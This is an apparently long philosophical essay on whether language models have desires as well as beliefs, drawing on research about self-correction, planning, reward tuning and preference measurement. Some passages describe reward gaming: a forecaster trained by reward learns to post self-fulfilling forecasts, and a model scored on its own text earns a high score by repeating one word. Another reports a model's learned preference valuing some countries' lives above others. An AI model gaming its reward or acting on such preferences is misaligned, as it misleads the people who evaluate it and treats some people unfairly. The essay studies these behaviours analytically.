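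Suppose a robot learns by reinforcement to reach its charger, and engineers then train a second network on examples to do exactly what the robot does in every situation. Butlin counts only the robot as an agent, even though the two behave identically, and some people will find this hard to accept. His reason is that the robot learned its actions partly because of what they led to, whereas the second network would have learned any other set of examples just as readily.

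A base model resembles the second network because it learned from people who chose their words for the effects they would have. Butlin's conclusion is natural on Millikan's account, where a state's function depends on its history, because training shaped the model's weights to predict words and not to bring anything about. Stalnaker defines desire only in terms of dispositions, so a copy that found new routes when the old ones were blocked could have desires whatever its history. Butlin's argument is therefore better evidence against a general desire to predict well than against purposeful behaviour the model learned from the people who wrote its training text.

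### Reading its own words as evidence

A base model cannot tell from the text alone whether it generated a word or someone else typed it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a customer at a fast food restaurant who asks a language model what is on the menu, and the model answers that there are cheeseburgers. The customer says that the menu has only tacos, and the model agrees, but when he asks again, it answers cheeseburgers again.

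To see how this could happen, suppose that cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely to be on the menu, and that restaurant staff always know which. If θ stands for what is on the menu and x for the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu", then after a member of staff writes the sentence:

P(θ | x) ∝ P(x | θ) × P(θ)

The sentence raises the probability of cheeseburgers from 0.5 to 1, because staff would write it only if it were true. If the model has never seen the menu and draws the same sentence by chance, the probability should stay at 0.5. Ortega and colleagues write this case as:

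P(θ | do(x)) = P(θ)

As with the boxes that hid a prize and a frog, the correction is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, marked by *do*. The corrected formula leaves out the factor P(x | θ), because the menu had no influence on what the model wrote. A base model trained in the usual way uses the first formula for every word, so it treats its own guess as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

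*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a more familiar example. A model has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in print usually know who it is, so the guess is now evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model may go on to describe the rest of Maxwell's work. The model continues from its own guess for the same reason it would continue from a name inserted by an experimenter.

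This mistake shows that, for a base model, writing is not much like choosing. Someone who picks a card at random knows that her choice is no evidence of which card will win. Ortega and colleagues mention a related mechanism in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system. Some scientists think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

Ortega and colleagues also show that the mistake can make a model keep repeating a bad choice. They built a model of an expert who plays a machine with five arms and pulls the best one 60 percent of the time. The best arm pays out on 75 percent of pulls, and the others on 25 percent. The model then imitated the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. In one run where it treated its own pulls as evidence, it pulled the third arm 19 times, even though the first arm was best and the run paid out only five times.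 In the three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

Another remedy is to train the model on what happens when it acts. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings were the same in every game, but the last five varied, and only the experts knew them. The network learned that the padlock opens once a player has set the last five switches, so it was far too confident when it had only guessed their settings. They then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its confidence and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16 to 17 percent of games.

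A predictor's early choices can also rest on wrong predictions of its later ones. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart in two thirds of games. But it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose two more.

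A language model writing a proof could have the same problem. If most people who try an elegant approach fail, the model may avoid that approach even when it could carry it out. A person who intends to finish a plan can take her own later steps into account, but this model treats its later steps as those of a typical author. Douglas and colleagues prove that in simple games like this one, repeatedly training the model on its own successes leads to the best policy. Each round also gives the model feedback on the results of its actions, which Butlin argues ordinary prediction training cannot provide.

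### Forecasts that make themselves true

If a base model wanted to predict well, we might expect it to prefer a predictable world. Suppose that a theatre posts a forecast every morning of whether the evening's play will sell out. If the forecast is 50 percent, people take their time and the play sells out half the time. If it is 95 percent, people rush to book and the play sells out 95 percent of the time. Both forecasts come true, but the second has a much lower average log loss:

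- for 0.5: −log 0.5 = 0.69
- for 0.95: −(0.95 × log 0.95 + 0.05 × log 0.05) = 0.20

A forecaster that wanted the lowest loss, and understood its effect on the audience, would post 95 percent. Training on a fixed body of text does not reward this choice. Suppose the text records 1,000 past evenings, and the play sold out on 500 of them. The network's forecast cannot change attendance on those evenings, so it gets the lowest loss by matching the records.

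| Average log loss | Forecast of 0.5 | Forecast of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast affects bookings | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| The text records past evenings, half of them sold out | 0.69 | 1.52 |

If the text described forecasts that had filled theatres, the network would learn that forecasts can do this, but its training would not reward it for filling theatres with its own forecasts.

Other set-ups would reward the higher forecast. The theatre could post the network's own forecasts, score each one that evening and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the network sometimes tried 95 percent, it would score better on those days and learn to post that figure more often. The theatre could also run ten forecasters at ten venues and keep the one with the best record, which would favour any that happened to post high forecasts. In both cases, the high forecast would persist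 because it filled seats, and on Millikan's account it could acquire the function of filling them. Similarly, if engineers rewarded a language model for how well it predicted text it had written itself, it could get an excellent score by repeating one word.

Retraining on recent evenings is a less clear case. Suppose that a forecast of 70 percent makes the play sell out 80 percent of the time. A network retrained on those evenings would forecast 80 percent, which might make the play sell out even more often, and repeated retraining could raise the forecasts to 95 percent. But the training would only have moved each forecast toward what had just happened. If a forecast of 60 percent had made the play sell out only 55 percent of the time, the same procedure would have lowered the forecasts, even though this would have raised the loss.

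*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* on the site If Anyone Builds It argues that training purely for prediction would probably produce steering eventually. One of its arguments is that the best way to predict something is often to make it happen, as when a scientist designs and runs an experiment. Unlike the scientist, though, a network training on fixed text cannot influence what it will observe.

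The site also argues that predicting complicated people would require internal parts that steer, for example by directing the network's attention to the relevant parts of a problem. This is plausible, but a part that selects which sentences to use in a forecast does not steer anything outside the network by doing so. A network might still develop a preference for predictable text by accident, and training on fixed text would not remove that preference if it never affected the forecasts. The theatre example shows at most that this kind of training gives such a preference no advantage.

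### Planned rhymes

A system that only predicts text may still have to look beyond the next word. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that each respond to one concept. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, six tokens before the model predicted "rabbit". When the researchers altered these features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

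Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning of this kind into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word. They point out that reading a future word from a network is not enough to establish either, because a probe could also predict the next word of a model that always wrote the same word and so had nothing to plan.

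Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The largest model whose features they examined, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, usually got this right. When they switched off the features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an". When they strengthened these features where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely.

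This is planning by their definition, but accurate prediction also requires it. The probability of "an" depends on which nouns are likely to follow, so predicting the article well requires considering the noun first. The "rabbit" feature could similarly represent the word that a poet probably has in mind. If so, it would be an intention in the same sense that Nora's wish to reach Paris is a desire, and it would shape the line without showing that the model itself cared about rhymes.

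Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in couplets. They collected 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of them with an exact rhyme. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did, so the models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward.

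Claude 3.5 Haiku and these Qwen-3 models had already been tuned, so they are not base models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* covers the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It reports no evidence of planning when Gemma wrote the carrot poem. Suppressing the "habit" features changed the words before the rhyme in Claude but not in Gemma. The paper suggests that Gemma improvises, combining cues from sound and subject late in the line.

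*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found no plan at the line break in open models. Its author injected words there, and in 1,545 cases the injected word appeared in the next line. It was the first word of that line in 1,540 of those cases, and the injection never redirected the rhyme.

These failures may be due to size, since Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models. We cannot tell from them whether a large base model would plan rhymes as Claude did, or whether Claude did so because of its tuning. Researchers could test this by repeating the carrot experiment on one large model before and after tuning.

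There is some reason to expect tuning to affect planning. Hanna and Ameisen cite a suggestion that prediction training puts little pressure on a network to plan, because the training text supplies the right word even after a bad prediction. A network that fails to prepare for "rabbit" never has to finish the awkward line it would have written. Hanna and Ameisen think a model that learns from its own output may face more pressure to plan, because it has to continue from what it wrote.

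## Chat models tuned by reward

Tuning by reward usually trains a model on scores for whole replies it has written. The scores may come from people or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a sum is correct. A chat model tuned this way has habits a base model lacks, such as declining certain requests or keeping a polite tone, and it is natural to say it wants to do these things.

### Reward with a penalty for change

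*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure for tuning a chat model by reward. Developers first train a base model on good example replies. They then have it write two replies to the same prompt, and people choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies. If one reply scores 1 point more than another, the standard formula predicts that people will prefer it 73 percent of the time. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it writes replies that score well.

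If only the score counted, the ideal model would write the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the scores perfectly captured what people prefer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

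Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the tuned model, and D is the measure of distance that active inference agents use to calculate risk. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result gives each reply y a probability of:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

In this formula, r(y) is the reward for the reply, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective in place of the reward, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave:

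objective = β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The distance D is zero when π matches π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best result.

Suppose a model gives one reply a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β at 0.25, tuning multiplies the 0.1 by exp(4), about 54.6, which makes 5.46, and leaves the 0.9 unchanged. Dividing both by their total, 6.36, gives the second reply a probability of 0.86. A model that always gave the second reply would earn more reward, but its objective after the penalty would be 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the tuned model. With β at 1, the second reply's probability would rise only to 0.23, and with β at 0.1 it would rise above 0.999.

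Real tuning only approximates this result. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule has the same form as this formula: the new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret tuning as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the probability of the evidence. They derive this with the optimality variable from control as inference, so the evidence is the assumption that the reply is a good one. On this reading, a tuned model predicts what would come next in text that scores well, so its refusal to imitate a poet looks like an expectation about such text.

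Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, and some methods that move a model toward a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. This may be good advice for engineers, but a Humean can again reply that the desire lies in how success is defined. Developers choose both the reward and β, whereas people do not normally choose what counts as evidence or how strong it is.

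Tuning combines the reward with the starting model's expectations, and the two are then as hard to separate as the prior and the reward of the robot that usually takes the hall. Someone who still has the starting model can separate them by dividing the new probability by the old one, but the tuned model alone may not represent them separately.

### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues use this division to work backward from a tuned model to a reward:

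implicit reward = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

They leave out β log Z because it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which reply scores higher. In the example, the implicit reward is about 0.54 for the second reply and −0.46 for the first. The difference is 1, as it was in the original reward. This result lets developers train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *From r to Q* (2024) writes the implicit reward as a sum over a reply's tokens, so researchers can see which tokens contribute most.

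We can therefore describe any tuned model as if it pursued a reward, so the description isn't evidence of a desire. Suppose developers train a base model to predict a million weather reports. The model becomes more likely to write about rain, so the formula gives it an implicit reward for doing so, even though it was trained only to predict text.

The implicit reward can also be high for answers the model never writes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to favour routes that visit every point on a map once and return to the start. On new maps, its implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3 percent of the time, but the model could not write a single correct route. This can happen because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has grown. If tuning raises the probability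 of a correct answer from one in a billion to ten in a billion, the answer gains a high implicit reward, but the model still almost never writes it.

Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Training that raises the reward for one reply can leave it unchanged, or lower it, for another reply with the same meaning. A desire to spare living poets should favour "I'd rather not copy her" and "I won't imitate her style" about equally, so an implicit reward this sensitive to wording would match that desire poorly.

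### Are strong expectations the same as desires?

We can read the same formula in terms of evidence or reward, so perhaps it makes no difference whether we describe a chat model's habits as desires or as strong expectations. The two descriptions are equivalent if we only look at how often the model gives each reply to a fixed prompt.

Changing the text partway through, as in the story about Nora, can help show whether a model merely expects something or wants it. Suppose an experimenter starts the answer to an English question in French, or inserts "7 + 5 = 13" into it. A model that merely expects English and correct sums should continue in French or use the 13, while one that wants them should switch back to English or correct the sum. Harmless changes like these are useful because training to avoid dangerous content is unlikely to affect the result.

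The formula also predicts what an ideally tuned model would do. Suppose the starting model would correct the planted sum 2 percent of the time, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds of a correction by 54.6, so the model corrects the sum 53 percent of the time. But if the reward depends only on whether the first line is correct, correcting the planted mistake later can't change the reward, and the rate stays at 2 percent.

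A Bayesian update can produce a model that works to undo a disturbance, depending on what the expectation is about. An expectation that the next sentence will be in English should weaken after a sentence in French, but a supposition that the whole reply will turn out well can persist after a bad start and lead the model to repair it. I think the equivalence between desires and strong expectations is plausible only for suppositions of this second kind, which stay fixed whatever the evidence and which a Humean would call desires.

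### Planted mistakes

In practice, many chat models leave such mistakes alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Some errors were as simple as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error / success rate after the user's error)

For example, a model that reached the right answer 80 percent of the time after the user's error, and 28 percent after its own, would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. These models could often correct an error in the user's message, but they tended to continue from the same error when it was in their own reply.

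We would expect this if a model treats its own words as though someone who knew the answer had written them, as in the cheeseburger example. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent. In ordinary text, a correction often follows that word, so we would expect a predictor to write one. However, people who want to get a sum right also overlook their own mistakes until something makes them check. The blind spot is therefore evidence against a strong, reliable tendency to seek correct answers, but it does not rule out a desire for them.

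The figure also depends on using planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction do not explain why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

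Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes much of the difference to training data. In typical collections of example replies used to train chat models, the median reply contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Tsui suggests that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages models to correct themselves, because a reply can still earn the reward after a false start.

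In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability, while pushing the models' internal numbers toward an unrelated concept, such as body positions. Llama-3.3-70B, a large chat model from Meta, sometimes wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the push continued. It restarted in 7.4 percent of replies and improved its answer in 3.8 percent. Four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1 percent. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they may have missed recoveries that the models didn't announce.

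When McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama the off-topic opening without the push, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of replies. Since the text alone was enough to set off a correction, the restart does not require a hidden desire to answer the question.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how well the model kept to the question while the push continued. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to continue from, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Some internal process may have resisted the push, as we would expect if the model had a goal, but an explicit correction may just be a stronger cue to stay on topic.

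One could extend these tests to language by starting the model's reply in French and varying whether the user can read it. If the model has a fixed preference for English, it should switch to English in both cases. If it wants the user to understand, it should switch only when the user can't read French, but so should a model that predicts what a helpful assistant would do.

### Selecting a character or building new goals

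A model that corrects its mistakes may do so because tuning has selected a careful character. On this view, which fits Anthropic's persona selection model, the base model could already portray such a character, and tuning makes it the one the model usually portrays. The rival view is that long reinforcement learning builds new goal-directed mechanisms in the network, which need not belong to any character.

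The formula does not specify whether the network uses old or new machinery to produce a reply that tuning has made more likely. It seems to favour selection, because it only multiplies probabilities that the starting model already has. Russo's result that imitating success strongly penalises making rare actions more likely also seems to favour selection. But extended training can make a very rare reply common. Suppose a reply with a probability of one in a million earns a reward of 1, and every other reply earns 0. With β at 0.25, one round of tuning raises its probability to only about one in 18,000. If developers use each tuned model as the starting point for the next round, four rounds raise it to 90 percent.

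The formula also applies to newer training methods. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) uses control as inference to derive a way of training language agents that act over many steps. Its framework covers DPO as well as GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. So the fact that training fits a Bayesian description is not evidence that it only selects a character.

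Some of Tsui's results do support selection. Phi-4, a chat model, recovered from its own planted errors 32.5 percent of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 70.1 percent, almost matching the 70.7 percent of a version trained to reason. Most of the reasoning model's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from using an ability that Phi-4 already had. Similar results for the Qwen3 models are weaker evidence because their reasoning and ordinary modes share weights. Reasoning training could therefore have created the ability that "Wait" brought out.

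Tsui also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples containing corrections, and its blind spot on the test problems fell by 76 percent. Those problems were mostly mathematical, but over 98 percent of the training examples were not, so the training more likely led the model to use knowledge it already had than taught it arithmetic.

McKenzie and colleagues had less success when they trained the same Llama model on examples of returning to a topic. The model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. This suggests that training a model to write as if it is correcting itself does not always make it better at correction, though the researchers tried only one training recipe and did not use reinforcement learning.

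A model can learn to correct itself from examples, so even successful self-correction does not show that the model's own training rewarded it for reaching a goal. Tsui tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate 600,000 solutions containing corrections, and the larger one had almost no blind spot on the mathematical tests. Butlin's second robot also learned from examples, by copying a robot that had learned by reinforcement.

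These experiments mostly test whether an ability already existed, while the dispute is about goals. A more direct test would have a tuned model play a different character, such as a careless clerk who never checks his sums. If fixing errors is a trait of the character that training selected, the model should let the clerk's errors stand. If training has given the model a separate goal of reaching correct answers, it should tend to get the sum right anyway, perhaps by adding a colleague who notices the mistake. Researchers could repeat the test at several points during a long run of reinforcement learning to see whether these corrections become more common.

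## Whether behaviour or internal evidence can separate belief from desire

Suppose the tuned model does bring in a colleague to correct the careless clerk's sum. It may want sums to be right, or it may want the reader's approval and believe that readers dislike mistakes. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs and desires together, so two agents that differ in both can still act the same way.

### Two ways to value a bet on rain

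A bet pays a taxi voucher if it rains tomorrow. Anna is 60 percent sure of rain, and the voucher is worth 1 to her in any weather. Ben is only 30 percent sure, but the voucher is worth 2 to him on a wet day. Both expect 0.6 from the bet. Offering them the same voucher for dry weather need not separate them either, if Ben cares less about taxis when it is dry:

| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
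| Credence in rain | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Value of the voucher in rain | 1 | 2 |
| Expected value of the bet on rain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Credence in dry weather | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Value of the voucher in dry weather | 1 | 0.57 |
| Expected value of the bet on dry weather | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Decision theory weights values by probabilities, as the planner in the lever box does, but here the value of an outcome o can depend on the state of the world s:

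value of an act = Σ P(s) × U(o, s)

Only the products of probability and value affect the choice. If the weather changes the value of every prize for Ben by the same factor as it changes the voucher's, he and Anna will make the same choices among all bets on the weather.

The statistician Leonard Savage removed this freedom in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever state the world is in. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 can then come only from the person's credences, so anyone who bets like Anna must be 60 percent sure of rain. But betting behaviour cannot confirm the assumption, since Ben violates it and bets just as Anna does. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to him without her, so he might prefer to bet that she will live, even if he expects her to die.

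Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can learn which of two things a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one will win her a dollar if it is true. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and we don't know whether it would want it.

### When the agent may be irrational

Savage also assumed that the person chooses rationally. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward function R, which stands for its preferences, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any mistakes the agent makes. An explanation fits the agent's policy π if:

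p(R) = π

Many combinations of desires and ways of choosing actions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a woman always drives to work by the shortest route. She may plan well and want to arrive quickly. She may want to arrive as late as possible but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would work. She may want nothing and drive by habit, or she may want to make exactly the movements she makes. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is correct.

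Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not single out the sensible explanation, although it looks simpler and scientists often choose between theories on that basis. Reversing both the planner and the reward turns the good planner who wants to be early into the bad planner who wants to be late, and this takes only a few extra symbols in a computer program. The habit explanation is at least as hard to dismiss, because it needs only a description of her driving, and any full explanation of her driving already contains enough information to produce one. They conclude that we have to add assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply.

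This result concerns explanations of behaviour, understood as a mapping from situations to actions. It leaves open whether her brain contains evidence about what she wants, and whether some assumptions are more reasonable than others. But it explains why we can learn so little about desire from the implicit reward, which can be used to describe any tuned model as pursuing reward.

### The best explanation as the whole truth

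According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour as rational. Interpretationists therefore think that once we know which of these explanations is best, there is no further question about which is true. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three standards for a good explanation of this kind: it makes accurate predictions, it makes them in many different circumstances, and they are easy to work out. By these standards, a desire for coffee is a good explanation of why someone is walking to a café, but a desire to fall is a bad explanation of why an apple falls, because we can't tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall.

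The same standards count against some of the odd explanations of the driver. Like the claim about the apple, the claim that she wants to make exactly the movements she makes can't be used until we know the movements. Goldstein and Lederman's version of interpretationism (2025) also requires that the hypothesis treat the system as rational, which excludes the explanation that she plans perfectly badly. David Lewis added a principle of charity, on which we should attribute the beliefs that someone with the subject's evidence and training ought to have. If Anna and Ben have both heard a forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain, this principle favours attributing the same credence to Ben as to Anna.

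These are the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said we need. An interpretationist defends them as part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, not as guesses about a hidden fact. If two explanations still do equally well, she can say that there is no fact about which one is right. This is easy to accept when they differ over whether Anna's credence is 0.60 or 0.61, but harder when one explanation attributes to a chat model a desire to spare living poets and the other attributes only a desire to conform.

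The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in terms of beliefs and desires is by definition an agent with such states. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. Lederman and Mahowald answer that people can be wrong about which explanation is good. A user might be convinced that ELIZA, an early chat program, had beliefs and desires, but an account of its stored responses would predict its mistakes better.

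Interpretationists arguably already have a case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. For example, if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. This is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by calculating from its weights. However, the example supports beliefs better than desires, because almost any desire that led the model to respond would produce the same additions.

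### Looking inside

Representationalists such as Fodor instead hold that beliefs and desires require internal states with the right content and causal role. On this view, Anna and Ben could have different beliefs even if they always bet alike, because something in Anna's head could represent the chance of rain as 60 percent and something in Ben's could represent it as 30 percent.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, judge language models by both views and reach a mixed verdict. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. In one of their main examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board. Probes could use the model's internal numbers to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

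Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether language models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, test their work and change plans that fail, which suggests beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. But users set these goals, most agents start each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

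They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might contain a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that a single desire, such as a desire to please the user, might explain all the varied answers, and the model might often say things it does not believe. This second reply relies on the freedom that Savage's assumption was meant to remove. If we can always keep the desire fixed and change what we think the model believes, no pattern of answers will be evidence that the model lacks the desire. We can test the reply only if we have another way to find out what the model believes.

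Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists, because researchers can inspect every number in a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that inspection will be enough. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and argue accordingly without believing it. Acceptance and belief both guide what she says, so a probe might not distinguish them. We would have to watch behaviour in different situations to see whether the state changes with the evidence or with what is at stake.

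### Measuring belief while the prompt fixes the payoffs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number could account for many of a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was, such as whether the patient had the disease, and 13 that called for a decision.

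Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. One question might ask the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. Another might offer a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not. In a third, missing a case might be four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who was 25 percent sure the patient had the disease and followed the instructions would say yes to all three. The bet has an expected gain of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points.

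Smolin and Wilder then supposed that the model had a single credence z for each case. For each decision, they fitted the equation:

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The number β must be positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. After fitting the equation on some cases, they inferred z for new cases from one group of answers and used that value to predict the other answers.

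For the most capable models, the predictions order pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions for these models remained accurate when tested on an area or a way of framing the decision that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Allowing each model two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably help. For the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered more than 90 percent of the full method's predictive power.

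This is good evidence that something in these models works like a credence. It is evidence about belief rather than desire, because the prompts fixed most of the payoffs. A model can treat the instructed payoffs as its goals for one answer without having any desire concerning kidney disease or points.

The remaining decision in each area did leave the payoffs to the model. For example, the model was asked only whether to recommend screening. Suppose it starts to say yes when z reaches 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. It then acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as a needless test. But Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by the probabilities that the model states. If the odds it acts on are really twice the odds it states, the same recommendations imply that it treats missing a case as only twice as bad. To read a value from the threshold, we have to trust the model's report of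 its belief.

The same difficulty appeared with weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which would reflect the models' desires rather than a failure of belief.

They also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. So a belief may belong partly to a particular conversation, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in their first reply to instability.

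### Measuring preferences between stated outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues approached the problem from the other side in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models pairs of outcomes and made them choose the one they preferred. For each outcome, they fitted an average value μ and a spread σ, and predicted the choices with the formula:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If the gap is as large as the combined spread, it should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

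The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences were less often intransitive. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth many times as much as lives in others.

The method treats each choice as a comparison of values, but beliefs may affect the choice too. A model might prefer that a new clinic open in one town rather than another because it cares more about the people there, or because it believes the other town already has a clinic. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to measure what the model believes each outcome would involve. The study doesn't measure those beliefs, so its gap is the opposite of the one in Smolin and Wilder's.

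Critics also object to forced choices because a system with no preference must still name an option, and small features of the wording may decide which. Asking each question with the options in both orders removes the effect of order, since a model that always names the first option will then seem indifferent. Other effects of wording remain. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express in surveys vary greatly with the format of the questions.

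Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not be a ranking of desires. A model could be reporting a settled belief about which outcomes are better, or predicting what a thoughtful assistant would choose. A desire should also affect what the model does outside a questionnaire. In the experiment where models could vary the quality of their work, they did not do better work for outcomes they had said they preferred.

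### Standards for belief and for desire

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet, at least roughly, before we call it a belief. It should be *accurate* on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be *coherent*, so that a model that believes Paris is in France does not also believe that it isn't. It should be *uniform*, so that the model represents truth the same way in geography as in arithmetic. And the model should *use* it to decide what to write.

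No single standard, such as accuracy or coherence, is enough to show that a signal inside a model represents a belief. One set of probes found a signal that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80 percent accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the signal was probably not tracking truth. A signal for "most Westerners believe this" could be accurate and coherent without representing what the model itself believes. To test whether the model uses a signal, a researcher can shift its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward "false" and see whether it starts recommending a newspaper in the rain instead of an umbrella.

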